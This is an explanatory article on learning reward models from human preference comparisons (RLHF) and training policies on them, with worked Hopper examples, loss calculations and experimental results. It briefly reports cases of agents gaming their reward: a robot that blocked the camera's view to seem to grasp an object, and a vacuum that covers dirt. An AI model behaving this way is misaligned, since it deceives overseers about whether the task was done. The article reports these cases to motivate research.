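# Learning a reward model from human preferences and training a policy on it: the procedure and why accurate reward models are hard to get

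## What preference-based reinforcement learning is

Preference-based reinforcement learning is a family of machine learning methods that train an agent, such as a robot controller or a chatbot, from judgements about which of two pieces of behaviour is better. Ordinary reinforcement learning needs a numerical reward that a designer writes in advance, which preference-based methods replace with comparisons from a teacher, usually a person but sometimes a program or another model. Most of these methods first fit a reward model, a neural network that scores behaviour, to the teacher's comparisons, and then train the agent to earn high scores. In work on large language models, the approach is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, note that the two names overlap heavily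 in practice, but they treat RLHF as the wider term because it also covers feedback such as corrections and written comments.

### A robot that learns to hop

Hopper, a simulated robot used in many experiments on this subject, illustrates how the parts of reinforcement learning fit together. In Gymnasium's *Hopper*, a standard version of the task, the robot is a two-dimensional figure with a torso, a thigh, a leg and a single foot, connected by three hinges. Every 0.008 seconds of simulated time, the control program receives the *state*, which consists of eleven numbers: the height and tilt of the torso, the angles of the three hinges, and six velocities. The program then outputs an *action*, three numbers between −1 and 1 that set the torques at the hinges. The simulator computes the next state, and the cycle repeats.

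With each new state comes a *reward*, a single number that measures how well the last step went. In Hopper it is

reward = 1 + forward speed − 0.001 × (sum of the squared torques)

with speed in metres per second. The 1 is a bonus for staying upright, which means keeping the torso more than 0.7 metres off the ground and within 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) of vertical. An episode ends when the robot falls, or after 1,000 steps, which is eight seconds.

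The *return* is the sum of the rewards over an episode, R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1, and values below 1 make later rewards count for less. With γ = 1, a Hopper that stands still for a whole episode gets a return of 1,000, and one that travels at two metres per second gets nearly 3,000. A Hopper that lunges forward at three metres per second gets more reward per step than either, but if it falls after half a second, its return is only about 250.

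A *policy* is the rule that picks an action in each state. It is usually a neural network, and it may give one action or a probability for each possible action. A reinforcement learning algorithm typically starts from a policy that acts roughly at random, runs it many times, and adjusts the network so that actions with good consequences become more likely. The goal is to find the policy with the highest expected return. The reward is the only training signal, so if it omits something the designer cares about, nothing in training pushes the policy towards it.

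### Why a reward is hard to write by hand

Hopping forward is an easy case, because the simulator already keeps track of speed and height. A backflip is another matter. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the company's researchers spent two hours writing a reward that would make Hopper do one. They arrived at

reward = backward spin × (1 + 0.3 × height + 0.1 × joint power + 0.05 × backward speed)

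where joint power is torque times joint speed, added up over the three hinges. Nobody could read the weights 0.3, 0.1 and 0.05 off the idea of a backflip. The robot did flip, but less elegantly, in the researchers' view, than one that had learned from about 900 human comparisons, which took less than an hour to collect. That verdict rests on looking at two animations, so it is informal evidence, though the difference in working time is plain enough.

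Wirth, Akrour and colleagues (2017), in *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, trace the difficulty to four problems. First, an agent can collect the reward without doing the task. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner that detects dirt only by camera can cover the dirt up. Second, a reward often has to both define the goal and guide the learner towards it, and designers struggle to balance the two. Third, some outcomes, such as the death of a patient in a cancer treatment problem, seem to call for an infinite penalty. Standard algorithms cannot handle one, so the designer picks an arbitrary large number. Finally, when a task has several aims, the designer must decide how much each is worth relative to the others. Even in Hopper, a metre per second of speed is worth as much as staying upright, because the default weight on both is 1.

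Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer rewards from demonstrations instead, but no person can demonstrate hopping by setting three torques 125 times a second. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, make the same point about robots with many joints and very non-human bodies. Their approach only needs people to recognise the behaviour they want, as someone can with a backflip even if they can neither perform nor program one.

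### Why comparisons and not scores

Christiano and colleagues asked teachers to compare clips rather than score them, mainly because they found that people gave comparisons much more consistently than scores, especially on the simulated robots. To score clips out of ten, a teacher has to apply the same scale over hours of mostly similar clips, and several teachers would have to share it. A teacher comparing two clips doesn't need a scale, because each clip is a reference point for the other.

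In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled test of this with 15 experts and 150 Chinese paintings, assigning five experts to each of three categories. The same experts both rated the paintings from 1 to 5 and chose between pairs. Agreement between experts on the resulting rankings (Kendall's W, where 1 is complete agreement) was 0.795 with comparisons and 0.697 with ratings. The experts made 45,900 comparisons and only 3,750 ratings, which would favour the comparisons, but the advantage remained when the researchers equalised the numbers. The advantage is moderate, and paintings are very different from robot clips. The researchers still needed the ratings to supply an absolute scale, because comparisons only put the paintings in order.

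A choice between two clips carries at most one bit of information, however long the clips are, and making comparisons can be tiring. Christiano and colleagues' contractors needed three to five seconds for an average pair. In *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026), which concerns assistive robots for people with paralysis, participants managed only about 41 comparisons in half an hour, or one every 44 seconds, and the task left them severely fatigued. Covering every pair of options would have taken 153 comparisons. The effort required seems to depend a good deal on what people have to watch and who is watching.

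### The two-step pipeline

In its usual form the method is a loop. For Hopper, it runs as follows.

1. **Generate behaviour.** The current policy controls the robot while the system records the states and actions. In the first round the policy is untrained, and the robot mostly falls over.
2. **Ask the teacher.** The system cuts short *segments* out of the recordings and shows them in pairs as video clips. Christiano and colleagues used clips of 1.5 seconds for their robots. They told contractors to pick the clip "in which better things happen", which for Hopper meant movement to the right, with height as the tiebreaker. Contractors could also answer "tie" or "can't tell", and the system discarded pairs of the latter kind. Each remaining verdict is a *preference label*.
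3. **Fit the reward model.** Supervised learning adjusts the reward model until its scores, summed over each segment, predict the labels as well as possible. Nearly all methods turn the difference between two sums into a probability of preference with a formula called the Bradley-Terry model.
4. **Train the policy.** An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm runs as before, with the reward model's score in place of the environment's reward. The new policy produces new behaviour, and the loop begins again.

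The reward model makes this practical because a reinforcement learning algorithm needs a reward at every step, far more often than any person could give one. While Hopper learned its backflip, the policy went through about 70 hours of simulated experience. People compared 900 pairs of 1.5-second clips, which is 45 minutes of footage, or roughly one per cent of the total. The reward model scored the rest.

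Comparisons can also be used without a reward model. Wirth and colleagues describe methods that adjust the policy directly to fit the preferences, and others that learn only to predict which of two options the expert would choose. Learning a reward model became the dominant approach. Xu, Suresh and colleagues (2024), in *Two-Step Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Actions*, say this is because a learned reward is a compact description of the task that can carry over to other settings, and because each step can use existing, well-developed tools. Kaufmann and colleagues add that researchers can evaluate the reward model before any policy depends on it.

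To measure how well the pipeline works, researchers usually choose a task that already has a reward, hide this *ground-truth reward* from the learner, and use it to grade the result. To save human labour, they often use a *scripted teacher*, a program that labels each pair according to the hidden reward. The task itself can also reveal part of the reward. Hopper's episodes, for example, normally end when the robot falls, which reveals that falling matters, so Christiano and colleagues removed the early ending and added a penalty for falling to the hidden reward instead. They also removed the penalty for large torques, because a person watching a clip cannot see torque and so cannot take it into account when labelling.

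### Online, offline and language-model forms

In the *online* form, the teacher labels new behaviour throughout training. As the policy improves, it reaches situations that the random early policy never produced. New labels can cover these situations, but someone has to stay available to provide them. Robotics researchers still use this form. For example, *SENIOR* (2025) keeps the basic loop but changes how the system explores and picks pairs to label.

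The *offline* form runs the steps once, on data collected before training begins. *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (An, Lee et al., 2023) describes the typical setup, which has a small set of labelled pairs (100 to 500 in the paper's experiments) and a much larger set of recorded behaviour with neither labels nor rewards. The reward model learns from the small set and then assigns rewards to the large one. The policy learns from these recordings and rewards without trying out any actions itself. This suits work where continuous feedback is impractical. But if the policy comes to favour actions that the recordings do not contain, no teacher will see the outcome and correct the rewards.

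Preference-based reinforcement learning is simpler for language models in one respect, because there is no next state to plan for. The user's prompt is the state, the complete answer is a single action, and the exchange ends there. Researchers call this kind of problem a *bandit*, after the slot machine. A segment is then a whole answer, and the reward model gives it one score. Answers are also easier to compare fairly because both normally respond to the same prompt, whereas two Hopper clips usually begin from different positions, so the teacher may partly be judging the starting point. Preference training of language models can be online, with people or programs labeling new answers as the model changes, or offline, with no new labels.

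### Where the method came from

Kaufmann and colleagues date the field to 2011, when two groups proposed it independently. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, in *Preference-Based Policy Learning*, wanted to train swarms of small robots. They had no accurate simulator for a swarm, and an expert could hardly demonstrate what a single robot in one should do. In their procedure, a robot performed a candidate policy and an expert ranked it against earlier ones. An algorithm fitted an estimate of policy quality to the rankings, and the robot used the estimate to choose its next candidate. Today's methods use the same loop on a much larger scale. In the 2011 version, the estimate was a weighted sum, and the researchers planned for a few dozen to a couple of hundred rankings. The other paper from that year, *Preference-Based Policy Iteration* by Cheng and colleagues, used preferences between actions,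 derived from a known reward rather than from an expert. Akrour's group followed with *APRIL* (2012), which actively chose its questions so that the expert would have fewer to answer.

Also in 2012, Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, compared short excerpts instead of whole performances, arguing that people can take in and judge a pair of excerpts more easily. In most of their tasks an excerpt was ten steps long. However, their expert was a program, and they inferred its target policy directly, without first inferring a reward function.

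In 2017, Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind combined the general approach of Akrour's group with the short clips used by Wilson's. They used deep neural networks for both the policy and the reward model, whereas earlier systems had needed features designed by hand. Their system learned to control simulated robots and to play Atari games from the screen image, and on several tasks it came close to the performance of ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward. Because each clip was so short, the team collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour's group had, in less than ten times as many human hours. The name RLHF came into use a few years later, as the method spread to language models.

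### The central difficulty

During policy training, the reward model is the policy's only guide to what the teacher wants. The reward model is trained on a few hundred or a few thousand comparisons, and people get some of those wrong. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants who judged the same pair of chatbot answers a second time preferred the same answer in only 68 per cent of 75 comparisons. A clip can also mislead a careful viewer. OpenAI describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead put its gripper between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to hold it. The reward model must also score every state and action the policy may reach, most of which appear in no labelled clip. An and colleagues plotted a reward model's predictions for Hopper against the true reward and found that the model had failed to capture the underlying reward. They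 were arguing for a method that does without reward models, and one plot on one task cannot establish how common such failures are. But Hopper's true reward is a one-line formula, and few tasks that people care about have a reward that simple.

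## Fitting the reward model to comparisons

For Hopper, the reward model takes eleven numbers describing the state and three describing the action, and outputs the predicted reward for that step. The training data contain only judgments comparing pairs of segments, not the correct reward for any step, so the fitting procedure has to find per-step rewards whose sums over each segment account for those judgments.

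### Choosing segments and recording labels

The first choice is how long a segment should be. Christiano and colleagues found that people needed a while to understand even a very short clip, but for longer clips the judging time grew roughly in proportion to the length. They chose the shortest length at which this held, which was 15 to 60 steps for the robots, depending on the task, and 25 steps (1.7 seconds) for Atari games. Longer clips were more informative per comparison but less informative per frame. With single-step segments for the robots, the team found they would have needed significantly more comparisons to get the same results.

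*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) varied segment length more systematically, using scripted teachers and 30 small grid worlds. Longer segments, up to 20 steps, generally led to better policies. The rank correlation between length and success averaged 0.80 when the teacher was perfectly consistent and 0.51 when it made random errors. Unlike a person, a scripted teacher never loses track of a long clip, so these results probably overstate the benefit of long segments.

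Both segments in a pair normally have the same number of steps. Otherwise one could score higher or lower simply because its sum has more terms.

The system stores each verdict as the two segments plus a pair of numbers: (1, 0) if the first is better, (0, 1) if the second is better, and (0.5, 0.5) if they are equal. If the viewer answers "can't tell", the pair is removed from the data. Christiano and colleagues' instructions for a pendulum-balancing task illustrate the difference between "equal" and "can't tell". Two fallen pendulums are a tie because the clips are equally bad. If a pendulum has slid off the side of the screen, the right answer is "can't tell" because the viewer does not know how it is doing.

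Ties are common in games where points are rare, because often neither clip shows a point being scored. They still help the reward model as long as there are not too many of them. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) tested scripted teachers with human-like faults in their benchmark, *B-Pref*. On a simulated four-legged robot, a teacher that called near-equal clips equal produced better policies than one that always named the strictly better clip. So did a teacher that skipped pairs in which neither clip showed much good behaviour. Forcing a choice between two nearly identical clips seems to add little information and may mislead the reward model.

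### The Bradley-Terry model

To learn from a verdict, the procedure needs to know how likely the current reward model makes it. Write R_A and R_B for the predicted rewards summed over segments A and B. The Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a way to rank items from paired comparisons, gives

P(A preferred) = exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R_A − R_B)))

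The probability depends only on the gap between the two sums. It is 0.5 when the sums are equal, 0.73 for a gap of 1, 0.88 for a gap of 2, and 0.993 for a gap of 5. Similarly, the difference between two chess players' Elo ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives the formula by assuming that the teacher perceives the true difference in quality plus a random error, then picks whichever option seems better. If the errors follow a logistic distribution (a bell-shaped curve) with a scale of 1, the result is the Bradley-Terry model. Reward is therefore measured in units of the size of the teacher's errors. Lee and colleagues make that size adjustable with a "rationality constant" β that multiplies both sums. Their scripted teacher chooses at random when β = 0 and approaches perfect consistency as β grows.

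The formula also assumes that the timing of events within a clip does not affect the teacher's judgment, because a stumble in the first step lowers the sum by as much as one in the last. And it assumes that nothing outside the clip matters, although Knox and colleagues found that people also consider where a clip starts and ends.

### The loss, with an example

The *loss* measures how badly the reward model predicts the labels, and training adjusts the network to reduce it. Nearly all methods use the cross-entropy loss, which for one pair is

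loss = −(μ_A × ln P(A preferred) + μ_B × ln P(B preferred))

where (μ_A, μ_B) is the stored label. For a clear preference, this is just minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the teacher's actual choice.

Suppose the current reward model gives segment A a total of 1.0 and segment B a total of 0.5. The gap is 0.5, so the predicted probability that the teacher prefers A is 1 / (1 + exp(−0.5)) = 0.62. If the teacher chooses A, the loss is −ln 0.62 = 0.47. If the teacher chooses B, it is −ln 0.38 = 0.97. If the teacher calls them equal, the loss is the average of the two, 0.72. The loss for a tie is lowest when the two totals are the same, where it is ln 2, or 0.69.

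The more ties a dataset contains, the higher its minimum possible loss. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) compared the actual loss with this minimum in nine games. The two were close in four of them. In Enduro, a racing game, the loss was more than four times the minimum, yet the agent learned to play well. Enduro awards points continuously for speed, so the scripted teacher strictly preferred one clip to another even when their scores differed by a single point. The reward model failed to predict many of those labels but did learn the events that mattered, such as crashes. A reward model with a high loss can therefore still be useful.

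Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) proved in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that, with unlimited data, minimising the loss brings the predicted choice probabilities as close as possible to the teacher's real ones, weighting each pair by how often it appears. If the teacher follows the Bradley-Terry model and the network is flexible enough, the probabilities match exactly. If the teacher does not follow Bradley-Terry, training still produces the reward model whose probabilities come closest, and nothing in the procedure reveals the mismatch.

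### Why a label does not say which moment mattered

Training changes each reward in the direction that lowers the loss. The size of the push on a segment's total is the difference between the label and the predicted probability. In the example, if the teacher chooses A, the push is 1 − 0.62 = 0.38, upwards on A's total and downwards on B's. If the teacher chooses B, the directions reverse and the push is larger, 0.62, because the predicted probability of that choice was lower.

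Since the total is a sum, every step in the segment receives the same push. If each segment has 15 steps and training moves each step's reward by a hundredth of the push, every reward in A rises by 0.0038 and every reward in B falls by 0.0038. A's total goes from 1.0 to about 1.06, B's goes from 0.5 to about 0.44, and the predicted probability rises from 0.62 to 0.65. If clip A showed Hopper landing badly and then recovering with a strong push-off, the rewards for the bad landing and the push-off rose by the same amount.

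Only other comparisons can separate the push-off from the bad landing. If bad landings appear equally often in preferred and rejected clips, the increases and decreases in their reward roughly cancel, while the reward for push-offs that appear mainly in preferred clips keeps rising. Reinforcement learning researchers call the problem of tracing an outcome to its causes *credit assignment*. Using a neural network speeds up credit assignment, because changing its weights also changes the rewards of similar states. But this can also raise the reward of states that merely happen to look like those in the preferred clip.

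A reward model fitted to comparisons often only partly learns which steps deserve reward. Ibarz and colleagues compared predicted reward with the true game score over stretches of 25 and 1,000 steps, and the two generally agreed better over the longer stretches. In Q\*bert, where the player changes the colour of tiles by hopping on them, the predictions of a model trained on human labels did not distinguish between covering one tile and covering two over 25 steps, but their totals tracked the true score well over 1,000 steps.

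Assigning credit imprecisely can even help. With 1,400 labels from a scripted teacher, Christiano and colleagues trained robots that did slightly better than robots trained on the true reward. The researchers tentatively suggested that the reward model had learned to reward behaviour that usually comes just before success, which gives the policy earlier guidance.

For language models the same ambiguity covers the whole answer. One label on two long answers does not reveal which sentence decided the matter.

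### Safeguards against overfitting

Christiano and colleagues' reward model for the robots had two layers of 64 units, or about 5,000 adjustable weights for Hopper. They fitted it to 700 human labels. Their Atari model took in four 84-by-84-pixel screen images at once, or 28,224 numbers, and they fitted it to 5,500 labels. Networks like these can overfit, which means memorising the labels they have seen, including the mistakes, without learning anything that carries over to new clips. Christiano's and Ibarz's teams took several precautions against this.

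Christiano and colleagues trained an *ensemble* of three networks and averaged their outputs. Each network trained on its own random sample of the labels, drawn with replacement. The networks tend to give similar outputs where the labels determine what the reward should be. Elsewhere their outputs differ, and averaging reduces their individual errors. The team also used these differences to choose which pairs to show the teacher. Ibarz and colleagues went back to a single network because choosing pairs this way worked no better for them than choosing at random, and the extra networks slowed down the updates.

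Both teams also held back a fraction 1/e of the labels, about 37 per cent, and used them only for checking. (Sampling with replacement misses the same share of a large dataset on average.) A network that has memorised its training labels predicts them much better than the held-back ones. To prevent this, the teams used L2 regularisation, a penalty on large weights that favours simpler functions. They increased the penalty if the loss on the held-back labels was more than 1.5 times the training loss, and reduced it if the ratio was less than 1.1, so that the network could fit the labels more closely. With a training loss of 0.40, for example, the penalty would stay the same as long as the held-back loss was between 0.44 and 0.60. Ibarz and colleagues changed the penalty by 0.1 per cent per training step, which could double it in about 700 steps. An adaptive penalty suits the online form of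 the method because the dataset keeps growing, so no fixed penalty is likely to be right throughout.

Ibarz and colleagues added random noise to the screen images so that the network could not rely on the exact value of a few pixels. They also added a small penalty on the square of the predicted rewards, which keeps them near zero unless larger values fit the labels better.

Both teams then normalised the rewards, shifting them to an average of zero and rescaling them to a fixed standard deviation, 1 for the robots and 0.05 for Atari. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number does not change which policy is best, but it does change how strongly the policy reacts to each reward during training. Without normalisation, that strength would change every time the reward model did. Ibarz and colleagues renormalised every 100,000 agent steps. They found the value 0.05 by trial and error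 and considered it important for stable training.

The last precaution concerns mistakes. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a teacher almost never picks the worse clip when the gap is large. Real people sometimes press the wrong key or look away, however obvious the answer. Both teams therefore assumed that the teacher answers at random 10 per cent of the time, and replaced the predicted probability P with

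0.9 × P + 0.05

The 0.05 is there because half of the random answers would favour each clip. The correction barely matters for close pairs but matters a lot for a label that contradicts a confident prediction:

| Gap between the sums | Probability of the expected choice | Loss if the label agrees | Loss if it disagrees | Loss if it disagrees, with the correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
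| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.13 | 2.13 | 1.85 |
| 6 | 0.998 | 0.002 | 6.00 | 2.95 |

With the correction, the loss on a single label cannot exceed −ln 0.05, which is about 3. The correction has an even larger effect on the push. At a gap of 6, a contradictory label would otherwise push both totals with a strength of almost 1, the maximum. The correction reduces this to about 0.04, so training largely discounts the label as an accident.

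There is little direct evidence that assuming a constant chance of random answers helps. Knox and colleagues added this assumption to their models of 1,812 human preferences, and the loss on unseen labels was 0.620 with or without it. But those models had only a handful of parameters and showed none of the overfitting to wrong labels that Ibarz and colleagues wanted to prevent. Lee and colleagues tried label smoothing, a related technique that softens the label instead of the prediction, for example from (1, 0) to (0.95, 0.05), and found it ineffective against wrong labels. One possible reason is that at a gap of 6, a wrong label softened in this way still pushes with a strength of about 0.95.

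### The missing zero point

Even a perfect fit leaves some properties of the reward undetermined, the simplest being its zero point. Adding 5 to the reward of every step raises the totals of both 15-step segments in a pair by 75, so the gap between them, the predicted probability and the loss don't change. Collecting more comparisons between segments of equal length therefore can't determine whether the 5 should be there.

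This is harmless if every episode has the same length, because the constant then adds the same amount to every return, but it can change which policy is best if episodes can end early. The Hopper that travelled steadily for 1,000 steps earned nearly 3,000, and the one that lunged and fell earned about 250. Subtracting 4 from every reward would change these returns to about −1,000 and about 0. Comparisons between clips of equal length would stay the same, but the policy would now earn more by falling over. Knox and colleagues describe the opposite case, a maze in which the agent gets a reward of −1 per step until it reaches the exit. If the learned reward is +1 per step, the best policy is never to leave.

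They ran into this problem with human volunteers, who compared short clips of a delivery vehicle on a grid of roads, where each move costs fuel. In the first 1,437 labels, both clips in a pair always had the same number of moves, so the data didn't show whether an extra move was good or bad. A policy trained on the resulting reward model scored −12.7, where 1 is the best possible score and 0 is random driving. The researchers then collected labels on pairs in which the two deliveries ended at different times, and set the reward after an episode ends to zero. With these labels included, a fifth or even a tenth of the data was enough for near-optimal policies. When they removed only the pairs with early endings, the score fell back to −12.7.

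That remedy assumes that people place no value on the time after an episode, which may be wrong if finishing early frees the robot for other work. Every alternative also makes an assumption. Christiano and colleagues gave all episodes the same length, and normalising the output to an average of zero also picks a constant. Knox and colleagues note that papers rarely discuss what such choices imply for the task.

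In principle, comparing segments of different lengths can determine the reward of every possible step exactly. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) proved this in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* for a teacher who follows the Bradley-Terry model and compares segments of every length, including a single step against nothing at all. A person would probably struggle to compare a single step of Hopper with nothing.

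For language models, the constant can differ from prompt to prompt, because people only compare answers to the same prompt. More generally, *ResponseRank* (2025) notes that learned scores are only meaningful between items connected by similar comparisons. If people compare poems only with poems, the data do not show whether a good poem deserves a higher score than a good recipe. This does not harm the policy's training on a given prompt, since the policy cannot swap that prompt for another. However, a score of 3 on one prompt and 2 on another is not evidence that the first answer is better.

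### Order without size

A teacher who never makes a mistake provides less information, because they always pick the larger reward, however small the difference. The labels therefore show the order of the rewards but not the distance between them. Ibarz and colleagues give the example of rewards of 10 and 11, which produce the same label as rewards of 10 and 100. The reward model can still learn something about size from sums. If a clip with one big event beats a clip with five small ones, the big event must be worth more than five times as much as a small one. But the data have to happen to contain such a pair. In Seaquest, a submarine game, the labels did not properly convey how much more valuable it is to bring rescued divers to the surface than to shoot enemies, which was one reason the agent never learned to surface.

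The loss does not determine the missing sizes either. If all the labels are consistent, doubling every reward makes every prediction more confident and lowers the loss. Totals of 1.0 and 0.5 give a loss of 0.47, whereas totals of 10 and 5 give 0.007. The loss keeps falling as the rewards grow, so they stop growing only because of regularisation or the end of training. The final sizes therefore reflect those settings as well as the teacher's opinions.

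The size of rewards matters most when the outcome of an action is uncertain. Knox and colleagues imagine an agent that can take a safe option worth 0 or a gamble with an even chance of winning some amount or losing 10. If the win is worth 11, the gamble averages 0.5 and the agent should take it. If the win is worth 9, the gamble averages −0.5 and the agent should play safe. A consistent teacher who compares the outcomes gives the same labels in both cases, preferring the win to the safe option and the safe option to the loss.

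Knowing only the order of outcomes can be enough where they are predictable, and exact values can be harder to learn from. Christiano and colleagues trained the robots' reward model on the true total reward of each segment instead of on comparisons. The comparisons worked much better, probably because the rewards varied so much in size that the exact totals were hard to predict. In the Atari games, where they had reduced each reward to little more than its sign, neither approach was consistently better.

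### What a teacher's inconsistency reveals

A teacher who is sometimes inconsistent can reveal size, because under the Bradley-Terry model the error rate depends on the gap. Turning the formula round gives

gap = ln(P / (1 − P))

If a teacher prefers A to B in 62 per cent of repeated comparisons, A's total reward is about 0.5 higher. At 73 per cent the gap is 1, and at 88 per cent it is 2. Skalse and colleagues proved that such noisy comparisons determine more about the reward than perfectly consistent ones do. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) draws the practical conclusion that the choice probabilities are enough to determine the best policy if the teacher sees everything that happens and follows the assumed rule.

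Knox and colleagues' experiments with risky grid worlds show that a teacher's errors can help, but not always. The agent could go to a safe exit worth 50 or to a risky one with an even chance of a gain or a loss. Each setting had ten grids, with 3,000 labels per grid. When the gamble was to win 100 or lose 1,000, the method found a near-optimal policy in all ten grids with a teacher that erred at the Bradley-Terry rate, but in none with a consistent teacher. When the gamble was to win 1,000 or lose 50, it failed in every grid with either teacher.

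Large gaps are hard to estimate because errors become too rare to count. At a gap of 5, the teacher picks the worse clip about once in 150 comparisons, and at a gap of 10 about once in 22,000. Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measure the difficulty with the quantity 2 + exp(gap) + exp(−gap), taken at the largest gap that can occur. In their analysis, the number of comparisons that guarantees a good policy grows with the square of that quantity. This is a worst-case guarantee rather than a forecast, but it explains why it is so hard to learn the size of obvious differences from a few thousand labels. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) illustrates the problem with two pairs of chatbot answers. The worse answer contains a spelling mistake in one pair and dangerous medical advice in the other. People would choose the better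 answer nearly 100 per cent of the time in both, so the Bradley-Terry model would treat the two improvements as equally important.

As *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* notes, real datasets typically have only one label per pair of answers, which is too few to measure the error rate for any particular pair. The network has to estimate that rate by pooling pairs that it treats as similar.

The estimated reward gap between two clips also depends on the assumed rule. Suppose a teacher prefers clip A in 90 per cent of comparisons. The plain formula gives a gap of 2.2. Allowing for 10 per cent random answers raises it to 2.8, because random answers now account for some of the disagreement. If the teacher prefers A in 95 per cent of comparisons, the plain formula gives 2.9, but with the allowance no finite gap is large enough.

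Comparisons can also be inconsistent for reasons other than a small difference in quality. If a stumble is hard to see on the video, people will disagree about it, and the reward model will assign almost no penalty to stumbling. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) shows that, without further assumptions, many different combinations of what people value, what they notice and what they choose by habit can explain the same choices. For example, a habit of preferring concise answers fits the Bradley-Terry model perfectly, so the reward model will learn it as part of the reward.

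## Training a policy on the learned reward

The second step of the pipeline trains the policy with an off-the-shelf reinforcement learning algorithm, one not designed for preferences. Christiano and colleagues wrote that any algorithm suited to the task would do. They used the usual settings, adjusting only the one that controls exploration. The algorithm maximizes the predicted reward even where it differs from the true reward, so if the reward model predicts too high a reward for lunging, Hopper will be trained to lunge.

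A learned reward differs from a simulator's reward in two ways that matter when choosing an algorithm. It changes during online training as new labels come in, and it is reliable only for behaviour that resembles the labelled clips.

### On-policy methods

An on-policy algorithm learns only from behaviour the current policy has just produced. It runs the policy for a batch of steps and estimates each action's *advantage*, which is how much better or worse the outcome was than expected. It then makes actions with positive advantages more likely and the others less likely, discards the batch, and collects a new one.

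Discarding data is wasteful, but it helps when the reward keeps changing. Suppose the reward model first gives Hopper +1 for a lunge, then −0.5 after more labels. The next batch contains only the new value, so the policy soon stops lunging. Christiano and colleagues chose on-policy methods for this reason: advantage actor-critic (A2C) for Atari games and trust region policy optimisation (TRPO) for robots. TRPO limits how far the policy can move in one update. The team worried that it would not explore enough as the reward changed, because a policy that has settled on behaviour an early reward model scored highly may never try the behaviour a later one scores highly. They therefore added an *entropy bonus*, a small extra reward for acting less predictably.

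In 2021, Lee and colleagues rebuilt this system for their *B-Pref* benchmark using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a later on-policy method. PPO also keeps updates small, but in a simpler way. Once an action's probability has moved beyond a set range, pushing it further does not improve the training objective. *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a textbook-style overview from 2026, describes the need for fresh data as PPO's major weakness and notes that it matters most for physical systems such as robots, where collecting data is expensive.

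### What 700 and 5,500 labels achieved

Christiano and colleagues tested their system on eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games. They compared training on human labels, training on labels from an error-free scripted teacher, and ordinary training on the true reward. For the robot tasks, they collected a quarter of the comparisons from the untrained policy and the rest at a falling rate, which had halved after two million steps. The reward model was therefore reasonably good from the start and could still adapt as the policy reached new situations.

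With 700 labels, robots trained on the learned reward did nearly as well in all eight tasks as robots trained on the true reward, although training was less stable. Human labels ranged from half as efficient as scripted ones to equally efficient. On Ant, a four-legged robot, human labels did significantly better than scripted ones, apparently because the instructions asked people to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright. The true reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but it was less useful.

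In the Atari experiments, 3,300 labels from a scripted teacher were enough for agents to match or come close to agents trained on the true reward in Pong and the shooting game BeamRider. Agents got near that level more slowly in Seaquest and Q\*bert. In Breakout and Space Invaders they improved substantially but never reached it.

The team then collected 5,500 human labels per game, which took about five hours of work. In most games, agents trained on these labels did as well as or slightly worse than agents trained on the same number of scripted labels, and often about as well as agents trained on 40 per cent fewer scripted labels. The researchers suggested that the shortfall might come from labelling mistakes, disagreement between contractors, and an uneven pace of labelling that concentrated the labels on a few kinds of situation. In Q\*bert, the agent trained on human labels never got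 past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In Enduro, the agent trained on human labels did better than even the one trained on the true reward. Random exploration rarely leads to passing another car, but people gave credit for any progress towards passing one.

Each human-label result comes from a single run, whereas the other curves average three or five runs, so small differences between human and scripted labels are weak evidence that either works better. The broad result is more reliable because it held across eight robot tasks. The method was also affordable. The team estimated that an Atari run cost about $25 for computing and $36 for labels at the US minimum wage, so reducing the number of labels further would have saved little.

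### Reusing old experience

An off-policy algorithm keeps past experience in a *replay buffer* and learns from it repeatedly. It trains a second network, the *critic*, to estimate the return that will follow each action in each state. For a stored step, the critic's target is

target = reward + γ × (estimated value of the next state)

The critic can learn from stored actions even if an old policy chose them, because an action's consequences do not depend on why the robot took it. But the stored rewards may be out of date. If three-quarters of the lunges in the buffer were stored when the reward model gave them +1, and the rest have the new reward of −0.5, their average reward is still about 0.63. The critic will therefore keep assigning lunges a high value even though the reward model now penalises them.

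The remedy is *relabelling*, which means replacing the old rewards with ones the current reward model computes from the stored states and actions. This takes some computation but no new simulation or human time. Ibarz and colleagues (2018) stored no rewards in the buffer and computed them each time the algorithm drew a batch. Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, relabelled the whole buffer after every update of the reward model. They used soft actor-critic (SAC), an off-policy algorithm that also rewards unpredictable behaviour. Relabelling significantly improved performance on a simulated four-legged robot.

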